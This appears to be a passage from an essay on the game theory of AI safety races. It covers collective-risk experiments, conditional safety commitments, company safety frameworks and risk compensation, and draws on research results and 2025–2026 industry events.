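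A regulator can require a safeguard whether or not the developer would bear any of the harm. This makes regulation the most direct answer for the largest harms, but it replaces the voluntary adoption that the epidemic finding depends on. The regulator also has to detect violations. Han and colleagues find that in long races, a high enough chance of detection limits unsafe development to low-risk cases. In short races, the prize is so large that losing the earnings from a few rounds hardly matters to a team, so a penalty has to slow the team down or take away the prize.

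### Groups that stand to lose together

Some AI disasters would harm all developers, including the careful ones. Economists and psychologists have studied similar situations by giving groups of people money and telling them they will all lose most of it unless together they contribute enough to a common fund.

In the best-known experiment, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), groups of six students had ten rounds to raise €120. Each student had €40, and a fair share of the target was €20. If the group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a fixed probability.

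| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that raised enough | Expected money left after paying nothing, if the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A member of a successful group who pays a fair share keeps €20 for certain, which is much more than €4 and much less than €36. As in the epidemic model, people contributed more when they had more to lose. But half of the groups still failed at a risk of 90%, even though their members would have had far more money if they had succeeded.

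These groups knew exactly how much they had to raise, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people are unsure of the amount. In their experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten and bought chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. If a group bought too few, each member lost €15. The average number needed was always 150, but some groups knew only the range in which the actual number lay.

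| Chips needed to prevent the loss | Groups certain to prevent it | Players who bought at least as many as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the researchers' theory had predicted. The dearer chips cost €1 each, of which the buyer got back €0.05. If the danger point lies somewhere in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and a selfish player won't buy it. The change comes at a width of

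15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

By the same formula, people would cooperate under greater uncertainty if they had more to lose. If each player stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 31.6 chips, and groups facing a range of 20 or 30 could succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss constant, so they did not test this. This prediction is still one of the clearest parallels to the epidemic finding, as long as the people who contribute are also the ones who stand to lose.

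AI developers are closer to the last row of the table, since nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to become catastrophic. Tests of dangerous capabilities could give early warning. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied such warnings in groups of six who had to raise an average of $120. When groups knew the amount, 90% raised at least $120, compared with 30% when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

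Other groups started with the same wide range and learned more halfway through. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, and 40% of groups raised at least $120. When the range narrowed to between $108 and $132, 70% did, but there were only ten groups in each condition, so the improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrowest range raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. A warning therefore has to be precise, and people who receive one may still stop short of full safety.

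*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that the way risk falls as people contribute also strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. Developers who believe that only a complete set of safeguards would prevent a disaster may see no point in adopting half of them, whereas in the epidemic model each mask does some good by itself.

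### Promises that depend on a rival

A later version of the race model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets teams promise each other to work safely before they start. In this model, the promise binds a team only if its rival makes it too. A team that breaks a binding promise faces a penalty that slows it down, imposed by the rival or by an outside institution. Teams that refuse to promise can cut corners without penalty.

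In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to promise to work safely, keep the promise if the rival does, punish cheats, and cut corners against anyone who refuses to promise. A team that refuses gains no lead over a rival that follows this strategy. At low risk, most teams make no promise and cut corners, and at high risk, most work safely without needing one.

For punishment to work, it can't slow the punisher too much. In one example, it reduces a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, teams are mostly safe in the dilemma zone. If it stops the punisher completely, some teams that promise and then cheat survive.

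The earlier paper *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers punishing every team that cuts corners, whether or not it has promised anything. Punishment severe enough to stop both teams makes safety prevail throughout the dilemma zone, but punishment can also discourage risk-taking in the innovation zone, where taking risks would benefit the teams. Voluntary promises avoid this problem because teams in the innovation zone don't make them. That is an advantage only if the risk-taking would do little harm to outsiders, since voluntary promises don't protect them from teams that refuse to make any.

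### What companies have promised and done

Several AI companies have published frameworks that call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Under these frameworks, a company tests each new model for dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a set level, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further.

*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, a November 2026 paper, describes imaginary players who follow a similar rule. They pay to find out how high the risk is and contribute to the group's safety only if it reaches a level they have chosen. Suppose that the risk in each round is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, that every player contributes from 60% upwards, and that their contributions prevent the loss. The group then suffers a loss in 18% of rounds instead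 of 50%. All of these losses occur in rounds where the risk is below 60%, so the protection this rule gives depends heavily on the level the players choose.

The frameworks have led companies to add safeguards as their models became more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is another example. Both companies acted before any law required these particular steps, and both accepted some drawbacks.

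The commitments were weaker where keeping them would have meant giving up more. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a public statement criticising Anthropic cited this decision in November.

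Other promises had conditions from the start. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would add little to the total risk in that situation.

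This reasoning partly holds for misuse, since attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model. It is weaker for accidents, because an unsafe rival does not make a company's own AI agents any less likely to cause damage. In either case, the clause lets a company relax its safeguards when the total danger has increased, whereas people in the epidemic model protect themselves more when their neighbours are careless.

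A conditional promise can also make a rival more careful. In the commitment model, the successful strategy is to act safely only towards a rival that has made the same promise. This works because both teams' promises are binding and a team that breaks its promise is penalised. A clause in one company's policy gives its rivals no such reason to be safe. The race model suggests that a company acting alone would eventually weaken its promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

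In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal closer to a mutual commitment. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

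Kaplan's objection affects both the choice of measure and whether companies would keep to the limit. If a company can secretly exceed the limit, its rivals can't punish it, and promising and then cheating becomes attractive again. The proposal shows that leading developers are willing to discuss shared restraint as the danger grows, but as of early December 2026 it had not led to an agreement.

### When better safety techniques lead developers to take more risks

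Even without competition over promises, a developer may respond to a better safety technique by becoming less careful. Suppose that cutting corners has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, so teams work safely. Someone then invents a technique that makes a disaster less likely even for teams that cut corners, and everyone can use it for free. The table applies the race model's learning rule and payoffs to this case, which the race papers do not consider, and shows when teams would start cutting corners.

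| Effectiveness of the technique | Disaster risk for a team that cuts corners | What teams settle on | Actual disaster risk | Payoff per team per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 90% | Safe development | 0% | 51 |
| 10% | 81% | Safe development | 0% | 51 |
| 25% | 67.5% | Cutting corners | 67.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 45% | Cutting corners | 45% | 42 |
| 75% | 22.5% | Cutting corners | 22.5% | 60 |
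| 95% | 4.5% | Cutting corners | 4.5% | 74 |

A technique that is 50% effective raises the disaster risk from zero to 45%, because fear of disaster no longer keeps the teams from skimping on safety. The teams are worse off if the technique is between about 14% and 62% effective. A more effective one leaves them better off, but outsiders still face a risk they did not face before.

The technique has its full benefit if teams were already cutting corners. At an initial risk of 60%, for example, they are already in the dilemma zone, and a 50% effective technique cuts the disaster risk to 30%. Better safety techniques therefore backfire in this model only when danger had been deterring developers from cutting corners and the improvement removes that deterrent. The jump is sharp because the model assumes that safe development carries no risk and that teams respond in the same way. Real developers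 would probably change their behaviour more gradually.

Techniques that make safe development faster have no such drawback, because they reduce the speed advantage of unsafe work. If unsafe work is 1.2 times as fast as safe work instead of 1.5 times, teams settle on safe development once the risk exceeds 72% instead of 78%. The improvement is small because even a slight lead wins the whole prize in a winner-takes-all race. In the epidemic model, however, making masks less burdensome could greatly reduce infections.

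Company frameworks can produce a milder form of risk compensation. If a framework allows a developer to release a model once its safeguards are good enough, the developer can use better safeguards to release a more dangerous model. Suppose the developer accepts an expected harm of $1 million a year. With a 90% effective safeguard, it can release a model that would cause $10 million of harm a year without safeguards. With a 99% effective one, it can release a model that would cause $100 million. The residual harm is $1 million in both cases, so the public gains a more useful model but no additional safety. If the better safeguard turns out to be only 95% effective, the residual harm is $5 million.
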